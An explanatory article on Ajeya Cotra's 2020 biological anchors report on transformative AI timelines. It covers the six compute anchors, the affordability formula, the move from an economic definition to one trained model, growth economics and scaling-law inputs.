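# The "transformative model" in the 2020 biological anchors report: from economic impact to one trained model

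## The 2020 report and the forecast it made

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report on when transformative AI, or TAI, might arrive. Cotra uses the term for software, either one program or a set of programs, with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which she defines as a roughly tenfold increase in the world economy's growth rate. She estimates how much computation it took to produce human intelligence, interpreting this in several ways, and uses the estimates as guides to how much it would take to train an AI system with such an impact. She then works out when someone could afford that much computation. Her median date for the arrival of TAI was about 2050.

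### Origin and purpose

Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose grants include work on existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The project grew out of conversations with two of the organisation's technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment. Cotra notes on the first page that the conclusions are her own and do not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

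Cotra dated the text July 2020 and released it that September on the online forum LessWrong. The release post, Cotra (2020), *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked for feedback, warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux", and asked readers not to share the main charts on social media without the reasoning behind them. The text was still a draft in 2022, when Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, published a visual summary of it. By then it ran to more than 200 pages with appendices, and the summary's author thought it had probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers.

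The draft has four parts. In Part 1, Cotra lays out the framework and estimates how much computation the AI system would use while running. Part 2 covers the data that training would require. In Part 3, she makes the biological comparisons and combines them into a single probability distribution. In Part 4, she turns that distribution into dates and answers objections. A Python notebook and a set of spreadsheets accompany the text, so readers can change an input and see how the forecast changes.

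Cotra said in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*) that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether there was a plausible case for a chance of tens of percent that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, had written in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% within 20 years, which is why the discussion uses the slightly arbitrary year 2036. If the case held up, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk relative to other existential risks, and more into existential risks relative to other causes. It could also make more specific bets, because over so short a period it could guess which institutions would build the technology and perhaps which designs they would use.

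Cotra thought priorities would have changed a good deal if she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years. Slower efforts would have looked better, such as working with high-school students, trying to influence political parties, and broad education that takes a generation to have an effect. Talking to the machine-learning researchers of 2021 would have mattered less than talking to people whose children might enter the field.

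The report also tried to improve on an older style of forecast, which Cotra associates with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In the 1990s, they and others estimated the computing power of the human brain, extended the fall in hardware prices, and expected human-level AI once a machine as powerful as the brain became cheap, say $1,000 or $10,000. The predicted dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objects that a computer able to run a mind is of little use without the right program, and that these forecasters underestimated what it would take to find it. AI developers now find programs by training models.

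### Training, running and FLOP

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers, Karnofsky explains training by contrasting it with ordinary programming. A programmer can write down every step for searching a database, but nobody can write down the steps for telling a photograph of a dog from one of a cat. Developers instead start with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and set those numbers more or less at random. They feed in an example, compare the output with the right answer, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the right answer more likely. After enough repetitions, the network gives good answers on photographs it wasn't trained on.

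GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A training run is the whole process that sets the parameters, counted as one project with one computing bill.

Running a trained model is a separate expense from training it. Once training has fixed the parameters, anyone with a copy of them can run the model on new inputs, and can run a thousand copies at once without further training. The developer pays for training once, and each copy adds a running cost that is usually tiny compared with the cost of training.

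The unit for both is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a speed. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is a speed, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It comes from a separate study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, which reasons that the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Carlsmith investigated many ways the brain could be doing more computation than that, as many people think such an impressive organ must, and found most of them implausible. The estimate is still uncertain by a couple of factors of ten, which matters because all of Cotra's estimates depend on it, directly or indirectly.

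For comparison, GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, took about the same amount, and Cotra puts its training cost at around $1 million.

### How much computation: the six anchors

The forecast has two parts. One is the 2020 training requirement, the number of FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. A transformative model is a single trained model that would have the transformative impact if many copies of it ran. The methods of 2020 include whatever researchers could design in about two to five years of trying. Since nobody had trained such a model, Cotra looked for quantities in biology that might indicate how many FLOP it would take. She calls these six quantities biological anchors.

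Two of the anchors are based directly on estimates of biological computation. For the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, roughly the first 32 years of life, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by about 1,000, partly because machine-learning systems learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3 had already processed about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. For the evolution anchor, she adds up the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. She assumes an average population of about 10²¹ creatures, each with the nervous system of a small worm performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, over about 10¹⁶ seconds, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

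The other four anchors start from the size of the model. Cotra assumes that the model needs somewhat more computation to run than the brain does, then estimates the computation needed to train it from how data requirements have grown with the size of existing networks. Three of the four, the neural network anchors, differ only in effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but a model that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first. Cotra measures horizon length in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. The genome anchor combines a long horizon with a very small number of parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes (about 750 million), on the reasoning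 that evolution selected among compact genomes rather than whole brains.

| Anchor | What it measures | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to about 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁷ (10²⁸ after an adjustment for cheap runs) | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Training a network of roughly brain scale, with a horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
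| Genome | Training a model of brain-scale computation with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same network as in the short-horizon case, with a horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same network, with a horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
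| None of these | A requirement larger than any anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

Epoch AI lists weights of 15% for the short-horizon neural network anchor and 20% for the long-horizon one, whereas Part 3 of Cotra's report gives them 20% and 15%. Epoch AI also lists slightly different medians for some anchors.

Cotra acknowledges how subjective the weights are, and she told Filan that nearly all the criticism she had received was about them. If the lifetime anchor were right, she reasons, many rich companies could already have trained a transformative model, and none had. She therefore rules out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and lowers the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ by an amount that shrinks to zero at the top of the range. This adjustment removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changes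 the other anchors. People who expect transformative AI very soon object that she has too much faith in markets and that the adjustment all but excludes their view in advance, an objection she partly accepts.

Cotra argues against the genome anchor by pointing to the lack of impressive results in meta-learning, which means training models to learn quickly. She calculates that if a genome's worth of parameters were enough, training a model to pick up a new video game as fast as a person does would cost a couple of million dollars, and researchers would probably have done it. She calls the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" because its assumptions are standard or a little cautious, and she thinks there is about an 80% chance that it, or something needing less computation, would work. She gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expects researchers to find ways of shortening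 the feedback, for instance by having people judge a model's intermediate steps.

She assigned 10% to "none of these" and could understand 25%, but not 50%. AlphaStar plays StarCraft well, and its entire training used less computation than, by her estimate, the ancestors of human beings used in one second. This suggests that evolution is a very inefficient way to produce skill, and that the computation it used is a generous upper bound on the computation needed.

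The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and Cotra told Filan that the full distribution covers about 22. The resulting range of dates is narrower than this might suggest, because the affordable amount of computation also grows by factors of ten.

### When somebody could pay for it

The other half of the forecast is affordability, and Cotra tracks three things year by year. Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given result requires. Hardware improves, so a dollar buys more FLOP. And the largest AI projects become willing to spend more, on the assumption that their backers believe they have a good shot at some extraordinary system. If R is the 2020 training requirement, A the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, S the largest budget in dollars and P the number of FLOP a dollar buys, then the training run becomes affordable in the first year when

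R / A ≤ S × P.

In 2020, a training run at the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, or $300,000 trillion, at Cotra's optimistic figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. She takes $1 billion as the largest budget anyone would have considered at the time, which buys 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms, lower prices and larger budgets would together have to close a gap of about eight and a half orders of magnitude.

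A single training run could matter so much partly because it requires so much compute. A model of the size Cotra assumes uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, so computers able to complete the medium-horizon run in one year could then run roughly 100 billion copies of the model at human speed.

She repeats the calculation for every value in the distribution of R. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution for which the training computation is affordable by that year. In Part 3 she treats the 10% on "none of these" as a world without transformative AI this century, an assumption she calls somewhat conservative. She described this share to Filan as shrinking from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100, as a rough allowance for breakthroughs.

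Epoch AI lists the report's main forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounds the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Karnofsky's looser summary is more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in 2036, and the spreadsheet gave about 20% for that year when Cotra went through it with Filan, double the figure in Karnofsky's 2016 post. Before she started, the organisation was already betting that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, and her forecast supported that bet.

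The forecast is nevertheless less reliable for the early years. Cotra told Filan that she trusts the median most. When she tried giving all the anchors equal weight, the probability for the next 30 years hardly changed, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years changed considerably. They presumably rose, since the lifetime anchor's share would more than double. Her own probability distribution was also wider than the model's, to allow for the model being wrong. By 2022 she had moved her median earlier, to 2040.

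Each of these dates is when one project could first afford the computation to train one transformative model. Cotra uses that date as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI.

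## From an economic definition to a single trained model

Cotra defines transformative AI as "a software program or set of software programs" that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. This definition specifies almost nothing about the AI itself. She told Filan that the world economy currently doubles about every 25 years, and that with transformative AI it would double every two and a half years.

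Her colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives her threshold as growth of roughly 20–30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world's economies. The two versions nearly agree, since an economy growing at 20% a year doubles in just under four years, and doubling every two and a half years requires annual growth of about 32%.

The number gives a more precise meaning to "transformative AI", a phrase that had often been misunderstood. Since 2016 Open Philanthropy had used it for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, but most people who met the definition took it to mean something much smaller. In a short note meant to correct them, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. Those measures changed much more after the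 Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The phrase was still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions of the term, calls it "far from obvious" what change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would mean. One definition in its table instead requires AI to replace people in at least half of economically useful work.

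"Growth" is also ambiguous. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's work, the economist Anton Korinek asks "growth in what?", since economists defined gross domestic product from a human point of view. If AI systems came to produce largely for one another, measured growth could be very fast or close to zero, depending on what statisticians counted.

The exact threshold makes little difference to Cotra's dates, though. Epoch AI's summary includes its author's impression that Cotra would have used the same biological anchors with a somewhat different definition. The arithmetic supports this, because the growth rate is not part of the comparison between the computation a training run needs and the computation a project can buy. It affects only the judgement about what sort of model would produce that much growth.

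### Why Cotra left the software unspecified

Filan wondered whether the definition left the program's form so open that it was hard to know what Cotra was forecasting. Cotra agreed that this made the forecast less concrete, but she still thought it was the right way to tell people what Open Philanthropy cared about, which was that AI progress could turn out intensely good or intensely bad. Descriptions of the software tend to start other arguments, such as whether it will be a single unified program or many technologies spread across the economy, as in the Industrial Revolution, or what happens if it has no feelings or can't love. An organisation deciding where to give money can set those questions aside if it expects the economy to start doubling every two and a half years whatever the answers.

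She also wanted a slightly broader term than artificial general intelligence, which she describes as a program that can do everything a person can, equally well. Software might transform the world without meeting that standard.

People inside the organisation used more concrete pictures. Cotra described one to Filan as "one deep learning model or a cluster of deep learning models" of roughly similar design, which together automate enough tasks to speed up growth by that much. She narrowed this to a single model when she had to estimate a cost.

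### One model, copied everywhere

Cotra estimates the cost of training a single transformative model, along the lines of GPT-3. The model has to be general enough to cause the transition when people use copies of it everywhere, but it doesn't have to be artificial general intelligence. She expected its abilities to overlap considerably with human ones, with superhuman performance at some things people do badly and gaps elsewhere. The question she ends up answering, as quoted by Epoch AI, is when the computation to train such a model might "become attainable for an AI development project".

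The definition covers a set of programs, but that question is about a single program. One model must therefore do all the work that a collection of models could share, and one training run must be enough to produce it. Cotra told Filan that specialised models and hand-written code might together bring about the economic change sooner, which is one reason her estimated date may be too late.

The definition has also changed from an effect in the world to a capability. Growth shows up in the statistics after firms have bought a technology, reorganised around it and learned to use it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work on this delay by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. In their account, a general-purpose technology requires large investments in organisation and skills, which the statistics initially miss, before measured productivity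 rises. A model, by contrast, counts as transformative once it exists, because of what it would do if people used it widely. Open Philanthropy had already explained, in a footnote to its note, that the impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of it was still to come, and that the organisation had a similar moment in mind for AI. Cotra's date corresponds more closely to 1810 than to the decades in which growth rose.

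The capability is also defined relative to a particular economy, the one that existed when Cotra was writing. She says that if somebody dropped the model into that world, output would double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. By her median date for the model's arrival, though, the economy would be different. She told Filan that she expected "some pretty cool advances" in various fields in the 2030s and 2040s. If earlier AI systems had already automated much of the work, a model good enough to transform the economy of 2020 would change the later one less.

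Finally, the report uses the date when someone could afford to train the model in place of the date when it arrives. A developer who could pay for the computation might still lack data, or simulated environments in which the model could practise, and Cotra gives these as reasons why the real date might be later. Filan raised another constraint, the time the run would take. A computer performing 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need more than 300 years for 10³⁰ FLOP, so a project might be able to pay for a run long before it could finish one. Cotra replied that developers can spread training over many machines. To train on 100 million examples, it often works best to process 100,000 at a time and take only 1,000 sequential steps. She thought this would probably hold for the low and middle anchors but was unsure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons.

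She also treats the fact that nobody has yet trained a transformative model as evidence that one is not yet affordable, and so gives less weight to the cheapest anchors. She told Filan that this made a price of $1 million very unlikely, but that it was no evidence against a price of $30 billion. The inference works only if companies would train such a model soon after they could afford to. If data or engineering would delay them by ten years, the absence of a transformative model in 2020 is much weaker evidence about its price.

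Cotra calls the foundation of the analysis the premise that some amount of computation in the biological range would be enough, if researchers had it today, for them to work out within a few years how to train a transformative model. If someone gives this premise a 10% chance of being true, Cotra's forecasting model can't give them more than a 10% chance of a transformative model by any date this century.

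### The virtual worker

Economic growth isn't measured in FLOP, and no transformative model existed whose computation could be measured. Cotra connects growth with computation by imagining a "virtual human", a program that can do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She and her colleagues believed such a program would be transformative if developers trained it in 2020. Since the human brain does what a remote worker does, an estimate of the brain's computation can serve as a guide to the size of the model.

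Cotra didn't expect anyone to train exactly this virtual worker, because it is such a specific target. She called it "sufficient if not quite necessary", but thought it wasn't far more than necessary, since something much less capable than a person on many dimensions wouldn't be transformative. The forecast depends on both claims. The estimated training requirement is too low if a virtual worker isn't enough, and too high if something much less capable would be.

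### Would it be enough?

The economic case for sufficiency is that the model could remove a limit on growth, the supply of workers. In standard models, output depends on capital (machines and buildings), labour and technology. Firms can reinvest output in more machines, but extra output doesn't produce extra workers, and Davidson points out that workers eventually have as many machines as they can use. If output is A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where A is technology, K capital and L labour, doubling K alone raises output by only 26%. But if a computer running the model can do a worker's job, reinvested output buys labour as well. Doubling K and L together doubles output, and if some of the new workers do research, A rises too and output more than doubles. The next round of reinvestment then starts from a higher base and goes faster.

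Davidson argues that a loop of this kind ran through most of history. More ideas meant more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from there to 3%. The loop broke from about 1880, when people in richer economies began having fewer children as output increased. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. With virtual workers, more output would again lead to more workers.

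This argument supports acceleration better than it supports the figure of ten. The speed of the loop depends on how much a computer earns relative to its cost. Davidson gives the usual equation for reinvestment, dK/dt = sY − δK, where K is capital, Y is output, s is the share of output that people reinvest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Dividing by K shows that capital grows at the rate s(Y/K) − δ. If people reinvest a quarter of output and a tenth of capital wears out each year, 30% growth requires each dollar of capital to produce $1.60 of output a year. A virtual worker that costs as much as the person it replaces won't produce that much, because its earnings go toward the computer that runs it, so its cost has to fall far below a human wage.

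On Cotra's figures it might, because the computers that complete a medium-horizon run in a year could afterwards run about 100 billion copies of the model, far more than the number of people with jobs. The short-horizon anchor gives far fewer: about 30 million copies if its median is 10³¹ FLOP, or 300 million at Epoch AI's figure of 10³², which is still under a tenth of the human workforce. Other people's computers could run copies too, so the total could be higher. But a training run that uses less compute leaves fewer copies to do the work, and the world might have to build computers for years before growth changed much. The early dates in the forecast come mostly from these smaller runs.

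A remote worker also can't lay bricks or nurse a patient, and if physical work stays scarce, it may hold back everything else. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, in a standard family of models, if capital and labour are complements (an elasticity below 1), automation can't sustain long-run growth without technical progress that makes human labour more productive. If they substitute for each other well enough, accumulating capital can be enough to sustain growth.

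The difference is large even in a toy example. If a model takes over a share a of all work and increases the supply of that work by a factor X, while the rest stays the same, output grows by a factor of 1/(a/X + 1 − a) with an elasticity of one half. With an elasticity of 1, it grows by a factor of X^a.

| Share of work the model takes over | Output, elasticity ½, unlimited supply | Output, elasticity 1, supply up 1,000-fold |
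|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 times | 32 times |
| One tenth | 1.1 times | 2 times |

If remote work makes up half the total, then at the lower elasticity even an unlimited supply of virtual workers would double output only once. That could look like transformative growth for two or three years, but Cotra's description requires growth to keep accelerating.

Cotra's side can reasonably answer that virtual workers would also affect the rest of the economy. They could design robots, direct people doing manual jobs and improve the technology that both use. Karnofsky includes this route in his own definition of transformative AI, which depends on automating scientific and technological progress. But research has diminishing returns as well. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while income per person has grown at a constant rate, which suggests that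 ideas are getting harder to find. To speed up growth, virtual researchers would have to increase in number faster than human researchers have, and some of their experiments would still need laboratories.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100, meaning more than 30% a year, is "plausible but far from certain". He wrote partly to see whether economics gave a reason to dismiss Cotra's dates, and decided it didn't. Her argument needs a stronger finding, since a theory can allow tenfold growth without predicting that virtual workers would cause it. The check also wasn't independent, because both worked for Open Philanthropy and he thanks her for extensive guidance, although outside economists reviewed the work.

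The experts in the survey Davidson relies on were far more doubtful. They all thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average under 5% a year to 2100, and their mean estimate for the world was 2.1%. Davidson gives their forecasts somewhat less weight because the survey didn't ask about advanced AI or unlikely outcomes, and the experts rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It warns against high confidence because the prediction applies economic models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, recent papers still disagree about whether growth will be explosive or limited by bottlenecks.

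Cotra's calculation doesn't account for this doubt. Her 10% for "none of these" is about computation, and doesn't cover the chance that training succeeds but the economy grows by only 8% a year. Someone who gave even odds that a virtual worker would cause tenfold growth would have to cut her roughly 78% for 2100 to about 39%, and add something back for more capable models that might cause that growth later.

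### Would less do?

Cotra concedes that a virtual worker may be slightly more than the job requires, and she allows for that when she sets the model's size. The larger question is whether a much narrower model could cause the same growth. The Industrial Revolution shows that narrow tools can transform an economy together, since no steam engine or spinning machine had anything like the range of a human worker. Cotra referred to the "distributed industrial revolution style thing" as one form transformative AI might take. But those machines worked alongside many other inventions, so they are little evidence that one narrow tool could transform an economy alone.

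The best candidate for a narrow transformative model is one that is only good at research, since research contributes to progress in every other field. It would also be easier to train than a balanced imitation of a person, if developers could pick the abilities that current methods handle well. A research-only model is consistent with Cotra's description of a model that is superhuman in some areas and has gaps in others.

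Bottlenecks restrict a narrow model even more than a broad one. In the toy example, taking over a tenth of all work with an unlimited supply raises output by only 11% when the elasticity is one half. At an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold supply from the narrow model doubles output, compared with a 32-fold gain from the broad one. Strong bottlenecks therefore support Cotra's claim that a model that does much less than a virtual worker wouldn't be transformative, but they cast doubt on her claim that a virtual worker would be. Weak bottlenecks have the opposite effect. For both claims to hold, bottlenecks must be strong enough to keep narrow models from being transformative but too weak to do the same to a worker without a body. That could be true, since remote work covers a great deal, but her argument includes no independent reason to think so.

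### Why choose one model anyway

Her reasons for the substitution are mostly practical. She told Filan that a transformative model is "something concrete that we can get a median for". A single model has one training cost to estimate, while the total for a set of programs would depend on the forecaster's decisions about how many models it contains, how specialised each one is and how much of their training they share.

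Computation also has a unit that people can agree on, the FLOP. Forecasters more often draw a line through what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, but Cotra objects that nobody knows what to put on the vertical axis. She had heard people say that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was 1,000 years away. Others had told her that vision, hearing, language and motor control were solved and could be put together in a couple of years. FLOP gives the axis a scale, whereas data and algorithms have no standard units, as Epoch AI points out. This is a good reason to start with computation, but it is not evidence that computation determines when transformative AI will arrive.

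Epoch AI gives some evidence for that. Many of the designs behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to train them. Larger training runs had brought regular, predictable gains. The computation used in large training runs had also grown about 10 billion times since 2010, while algorithms had become 44 times more efficient since 2012. This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 44 comes from computer vision and measures how much less computation a newer algorithm needed to match an older result. It leaves out whatever new algorithms made possible for the first time.

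The choice also fitted the time, since the leading systems of 2020, including GPT-3, were large single models. Forecasters could extend the existing practice of training one enormous model without guessing at inventions. Epoch AI calls this an unusually brute-force approach and suggests that the date it gives could be a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI, meaning a date by which it has probably happened, since cheaper routes may turn up first. That reasoning applies to the step from a set of programs to one. The other two steps, from growth to capability and from arrival to affordability, can make the date too early, so the bound depends on the assumption that data, training time and the wider economy cause no long delay.

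## How the single model is given a size and a training cost

Because the target is a virtual worker, the calculation can start from the speed of the human brain. Cotra gets from that speed to the computation needed for training by estimating how much computation the model uses while running, how many parameters it has, and how much experience it takes to set them. For most of the anchors, she makes these estimates for a single model that can do the whole job.

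### From the brain to the running model

Cotra's central figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and her central figure for the model is ten times that, about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. She told Filan that the difference comes from two adjustments. She takes off one order of magnitude because a transformative model can be somewhat less capable than a brain and doesn't have to do as many things. She then adds about two because the things people design tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than what evolution has produced.

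Measuring computation per subjective second allows a fair comparison between a person and a model that runs faster than a person thinks. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* quotes Cotra's example of a language model. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for the model is the time it takes to process three or four words. If the model runs on 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, it uses as much computation per subjective second as the brain does.

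The evidence for the upward adjustment comes from comparing other technologies with nature. Eyes have more megapixels than cameras, if sharpness of vision is converted into pixels, and are smaller and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. In Part 3, Cotra cites a brief comparison by Christiano that found human artifacts typically use about 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. This is loose evidence about neural networks, and she acknowledges that the answer depends on the measure used.

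The adjustment also has to allow for the date. Cotra admitted to Filan that someone could have made the basic argument about the brain's speed at any time since about 1950, when a program as good as a brain would have needed far more computation than in 2020. She tried to account for this by looking at how quickly human designs were catching up with natural ones, and by using a wide probability distribution for the model's size. Shifting that distribution by ten years' worth of algorithmic progress in either direction changes little.

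Generality matters most in the downward adjustment, where Cotra subtracts only one order of magnitude because she wants a model nearly as versatile as the virtual worker. If the model had to do only one kind of work, she would have less reason to keep her estimate so close to the figure for the brain.

### From running cost to parameters

A model with more parameters needs more training data, so Cotra next estimates how many parameters the transformative model has. She bases this on how much computation existing networks do per parameter. In a typical network, one forward pass (a single run from input to output) uses between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter.

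She then asks how many forward passes a second the model would need to keep up with a person, and settles on 0.1 to 10. Synapses fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four, so a model that handled one word per pass would need a few passes a second. Human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, or closer to 100 for fighter pilots and the best video game players, so matching it would take 4 to 10 passes a second.

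Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing the 10¹⁶ FLOP per second needed to run the model by these values gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra thinks the lower parameter counts are somewhat more likely, because researchers would want to save on data. For simplicity, she divides 10¹⁶ by about 30, which gives a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. This is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and nearly 2,000 times GPT-3's parameter count.

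### The formula and a worked case

Cotra's formula for the three neural network anchors and the genome anchor is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Computation the model uses per subjective second | 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| H | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point | From 1 second to 32 years |
| P | Number of parameters | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
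| K | A constant that sets the overall amount of data | 1,700 |
| α | An exponent that sets how fast the need for data grows with the model | 0.8 |

The number of data points is K × P^α, and processing each one takes F × H computation, so the total computation is their product. Because α is below 1, doubling the number of parameters raises the number of data points by only about 74%.

Cotra works through the case of a model that learns to play unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. A person needs a few hours to get good at a new game, and she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She assumes the model has to be somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, and picks F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹. The steps are:

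- P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10⁷.
- Multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points, each an hour of play.
- Each hour takes 3,600 × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
- The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

The line printed in Part 3 has 10¹¹ in place of the number of parameters, which would give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Cotra's stated total is correct for 3 × 10⁹ parameters. She thinks nobody had demonstrated such a model because the skill isn't worth the $200 million price.

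The same steps work for the transformative model. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, it needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, a little over two per parameter. If each data point lasts about nine subjective hours, the middle of the medium-horizon range, processing it takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the whole training run takes about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. She combines whole probability distributions, and the median of the result needn't equal the product of the central values.

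The values of K and α come mainly from language models. Cotra told Filan that her main source was a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who had measured how performance changed across models of 100,000 to one billion parameters. OpenAI's work on GPT-3 extended the pattern to 175 billion, and a study of models that handle both images and text found a similar pattern. Cotra thought this evidence was about as good as could be hoped for, but the research was only a year old and covered few kinds of model.

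According to *Scaling Laws*, the original measurements were flawed because Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training), which they had designed for about 130 billion tokens. This made training smaller models on fewer tokens look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues identified the problem in their "Chinchilla" paper. Developers had been training models that were too large, including GPT-3, on too little data.

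If data requirements grow faster with model size than Cotra assumed, her estimate of training compute is too low. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* considers it more likely than not that the number of data points should be proportional to the number of parameters, which means an α of 1. If α is 1 and K is adjusted so that the formula still gives the same answer for a model of GPT-3's size, the transformative model needs about 4.4 times as much data. This increase is small compared with the other uncertainties in the formula.

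It matters more that the data points differ so much from the ones in the measurements. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), clear scaling laws still exist only for how well a model predicts unseen text from a fixed source, given its number of parameters and the amount of text drawn from that source. The essay also says that scaling works much more broadly than that, but a rule for how many words a model must read is weak evidence about how many hour-long games or year-long projects it must attempt.

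### What counts as a data point

H, the effective horizon length, depends on what counts as a data point. A data point can be a single word for a language model or a ten-minute game for a model that plays StarCraft. Cotra also gave Filan the examples of a student who spends an hour on a textbook problem before checking the answer, and an animal that lives for years and then either has or hasn't reproduced.

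Training compute depends heavily on how long each data point lasts. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, a one-second data point takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, while a one-year data point takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly as much as training GPT-3.

Filan suggested that horizon length might be much the same as noise, the random variation in the signal that a model learns from. Cotra thought the two were related but different. If developers gave an image classifier feedback on only half its answers, the signal would be noisier, but they could make up for that by showing it more images at once. A robot that has to walk to the kitchen, put on a pot of coffee, wait and pour it may get a clear signal, but only at the end. Running more examples in parallel doesn't shorten the wait, so developers would have to reward the steps along the way.

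She separates noise from horizon length because she is fairly comfortable assuming that future tasks will be about as noisy as present ones, but not that their horizons will be as short. Horizons had grown from about seven seconds in 2015 Atari games to five or ten minutes in Dota and StarCraft by 2020, and harder real-world tasks would probably lengthen them further.

Cotra calls H "currently my biggest source of uncertainty", because she finds every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. In the interview she ranked H second in importance, after the brain's speed. These statements can both be true because H covers nine orders of magnitude but enters only the formula, while every anchor depends on the brain's speed, which is uncertain by only a couple of orders of magnitude.

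### Why one model might need years of feedback

In her argument for long horizons, Cotra writes that "for a single model to have a transformative impact on its own", it would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. To speed up growth tenfold, it would have to either replace workers across a large part of the economy, which means learning each job as it goes, or speed up research enormously, which means mastering unfamiliar fields with little human help.

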